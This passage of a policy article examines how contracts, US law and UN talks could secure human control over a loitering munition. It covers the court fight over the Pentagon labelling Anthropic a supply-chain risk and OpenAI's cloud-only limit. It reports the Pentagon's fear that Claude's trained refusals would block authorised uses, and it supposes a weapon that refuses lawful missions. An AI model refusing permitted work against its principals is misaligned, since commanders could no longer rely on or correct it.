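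The Pentagon buys many prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. The standard terms on inspection, correction and data do not apply automatically, so the Pentagon and the company have to negotiate them. If the company won its agreement in a competition and completes the prototype successfully, the Pentagon can give it a production contract without holding another competition. If the agreement defines success as hitting a tank in three demonstrations, the company could go on to build thousands of munitions before anyone has tested the stop order.

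An army that lacks data rights has less power over its supplier for as long as it owns the weapon. Under US rules, the government's rights depend largely on who paid for the development. If taxpayers paid for all of it, the government can generally share the software and technical data freely. If the company paid, the government has narrower rights and often can't share them with a competitor. A supplier that trained its image classifier with its own money could therefore stop the army from hiring another firm to repair it. The army's threat to end the contract is also weaker, because a new supplier would have to start again.

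The contract has to list the trained model, the training records and the test results as items the supplier must deliver, with dates and file formats, because a right to use data does not by itself oblige the supplier to deliver any. It also has to give the army test access. For the munition, this would include spare munitions, a way to feed false signals into the receiver, and permission for outside specialists to attack the model. The army needs this access after every update as well as before acceptance, because otherwise it can check a new version only by flying it.

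### A vague principle as a contract term

In October 2026 the Pentagon showed that it can put a broad principle into a standard contract. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's new procurement guidance carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI" by requiring large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". If the Pentagon sends a supplier written notice of an output that appears to violate these principles, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. The Pentagon intends the provisions to be material terms, so it would have contractual grounds to act if a supplier failed to take required corrective action.

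The guidance also covers subcontractors. Suppliers may have to provide documentation on the model and a way for users to report bad outputs. Officials can adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase. The templates concern only language models, so none of this applies to the munition's image classifier, but the White House budget office has told agencies to consider similar requirements for other AI.

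"Ideological neutrality" is at least as hard to measure as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The templates deal with this partly by letting a complaint about a single output start a process with a deadline, so the department does not need a complete definition of neutrality before it signs. The same approach would suit failures of human control that no tester foresaw. However, the parties can still disagree about whether a violation occurred, and the process starts only after something has gone wrong.

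For a weapon, 15 business days is also slow. An army that launches 20 munitions a day would launch 420 in those three weeks. A version for the munition might read as follows, with invented figures except for the 15 days:

> If a munition in service appears not to have executed a stop order that reached it in time, the army may suspend use of that software version at once. The supplier shall state within 24 hours whether other munitions could have the same fault, and identify the cause and propose a correction within 15 business days. The supplier shall pay for the correction and for repeating the affected tests, unless the munition was operating outside the conditions in the contract.

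The army could use this clause only if its logs established when the order arrived.

### Can a supplier bind the army?

These remedies are useless if the army prefers a fast munition to one that stops. The army can waive any term that is for its own benefit, and the supplier has no reason to object. A farmer whose lorry is in the square is not a party to the contract and generally can't make the army insist on the test.

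Some suppliers try to limit the buyer through terms of use. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract. In a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, but insisted in September on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

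In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. His department ordered its organisations to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Emil Michael gave the government's argument in a television interview in November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", and said that a company whose terms stop those developers from doing what the department needs is a risk to that chain. The restrictions he mentioned, on battlefield management and weapons development, are broader than the two in Anthropic's petition.

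A more general argument for his position is that elected officials answer to voters for how a country fights, and the law already limits them, while a company's managers answer to its owners. A commander also can't plan around software that might not carry out a lawful order. If a munition failed to strike a tank because its maker disapproved of the mission, soldiers could die. However, US law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so if a contract allows "all lawful uses", human control would depend mainly on policies that the department can rewrite.

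Courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California set aside one, partly because the law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product under the second law, whatever the motive. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might block functions the Pentagon considered authorised by contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

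Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Searches of public sources up to early December found no decision on the request.

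The ruling concerned restrictions that the buyer had rejected. If the army asks for a control station that refuses squares with sides longer than 5 km, the supplier is only delivering what the army ordered. A supplier that added the same limit itself might now worry about being treated as a risk. Suppliers therefore have reason to get control features written into the contract as the buyer's requirements, but the buyer can then order their removal.

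### Does cloud-only deployment keep a model out of weapons?

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic. The agreement bars the use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". To enforce this, OpenAI relies partly on a technical limit, which Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains. Its models run only in data centres, not on "edge devices" such as drones. The reasoning is that an autonomous weapon has to carry its own model, because an enemy can cut its connection to a data centre.

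An inspector could check this limit fairly easily by examining the munition's software and cutting its link. But the check would show only where the model runs, not whether a person chooses the target. While the link works, a model in a data centre could analyse the munition's video, pick out a vehicle and send its position to a small onboard program that guides the dive, all without a person taking part. If this took 3 seconds, the munition would fly only 90 m while still searching at its cruising speed of 30 m/s. Anthropic rejected the distinction based on where the model runs for similar reasons, according to reporting by The Atlantic that Transformer cites.

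OpenAI's agreement also provides for human approval of some high-stakes decisions, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires a person to decide. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so this promise adds little for a weapon like the munition. OpenAI says software that monitors how its models are used will help it check compliance, but a source told The Verge that such software could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a target before a strike. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company does not "get to make operational decisions" about what the Pentagon does with its technology.

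### The Coons-Reed bill

Congress has more power over the army than any supplier does. In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill has a narrower rule that covers only the use of AI to plan attacks. The table compares the directive with the Coons-Reed bill as introduced.

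| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules | The Pentagon | Congress |
| When the first review happens | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who reviews the weapon | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs at each stage | The under secretary for research and engineering, who consults the vice chairman before fielding |
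| When a weapon needs a new review | After some substantial changes | When its verification expires after three years |
| Main waiver | The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need | The under secretary can temporarily waive the updated legal review |

Reviewing weapons before prototyping would catch projects that now get far into development under prototype agreements. But the bill would give the main decision to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds, and remove the under secretary for policy from the reviews. So an official whose job is to speed up new technology would judge whether that technology allows enough human control.

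The bill also sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment". Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate to high risk. The munition would clearly be Level 2. But despite their name, the levels describe risk, and the bill's duties for weapons are the same at both. It does not require that the operator of a Level 2 weapon have more time, a better screen or a more reliable stop order.

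Under the bill, a verification would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". A supplier that updated its software monthly could release 36 versions in that time. The bill partly addresses this by requiring tests of later changes to make sure "critical safety features have not been degraded". It would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for testing, whichever route the army used to buy the weapon, so a munition on the rapid "middle tier" route would no longer fall outside its mandate. After its recent cuts, the office would need many more people to do this.

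Ten categories are exempt, among them mines, unguided munitions, and operator-supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks on equipment targets. The broadest exemption is for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The defence secretary could exempt such a weapon after a review found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, if no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. This is reasonable if the evidence is good, but the bill's testing duties apply only to systems covered by its general policy, so exempting a weapon would also remove those duties, including the duty to test later changes.

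The under secretary can temporarily waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. This wording sets no upper limit, though the drafters may have meant "no longer than one year".

The U.S. Senate bill would forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", with no exempt categories. Like the directive, it doesn't define "appropriate". The bill would require the secretary to report to Congress every year until 2037, but it sets no penalty for violations. Lawmakers would have to enforce it through hearings and budgets, and the army would still have to write the numbers into each contract.

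### The case for a treaty

Congress can repeal its own laws, and those laws do not bind other countries. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, calls for a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and control the rest. The convention, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch calls a treaty negotiation with a deadline "the only credible way" for states to respond. The three groups fear that once armies depend on autonomous weapons, long-standing legal protections for civilians will weaken.

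The states that object give several reasons. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, thinks autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security threats. The United States asked for more work on how existing law applies and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States proposed a five-year timetable for non-binding guidelines before the review conference in November.

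The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal treaty negotiations but failed to get consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument they develop should become a binding protocol, A News reports.

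Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined that treaty, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, which suggests that a treaty can influence countries outside it. But the United States was not legally bound by the ban, and in 2024 it agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

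### What the international text says about human control

The experts' report of 4 September is the closest thing to an agreed international text on autonomous weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's wording, which covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. Because this wording depends on what a weapon can do rather than how an army chooses to use it, a munition with a software setting that makes it wait for approval could still be covered if an operator could switch the setting off.

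According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, the group's chair also stated for the record that the definition covers a weapon if people specify only a class of target and the weapon selects which ones to attack. The loitering munition therefore counts as autonomous under both the report and Directive 3000.09.

The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the laws of war. An earlier draft had "human judgment and control". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original order but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets a square area and a time limit before launch could plausibly claim indirect control, so the wording does not settle whether an operator must be able to stop the munition.

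Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the references to control as creating no new legal standard, not requiring constant direct control, and not obliging anyone to share source code or training data. On that reading, an outside inspector would have no right to check whether a weapon met a standard, even an agreed one.

The draft that states received in July was more detailed. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised its specific measures for applying human judgment and control, and its requirement for testing in realistic and varied environments. The ICRC also objected that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks. States then changed the text again. Austria complained that a few delegations had made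 fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice.

France listed the questions the experts still have to settle, including the technical characteristics of tests, legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, and how accountability would work in practice. A buyer has to settle most of them before signing a contract. The experts have until late 2028, more than a year after the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare command is due to begin operating.
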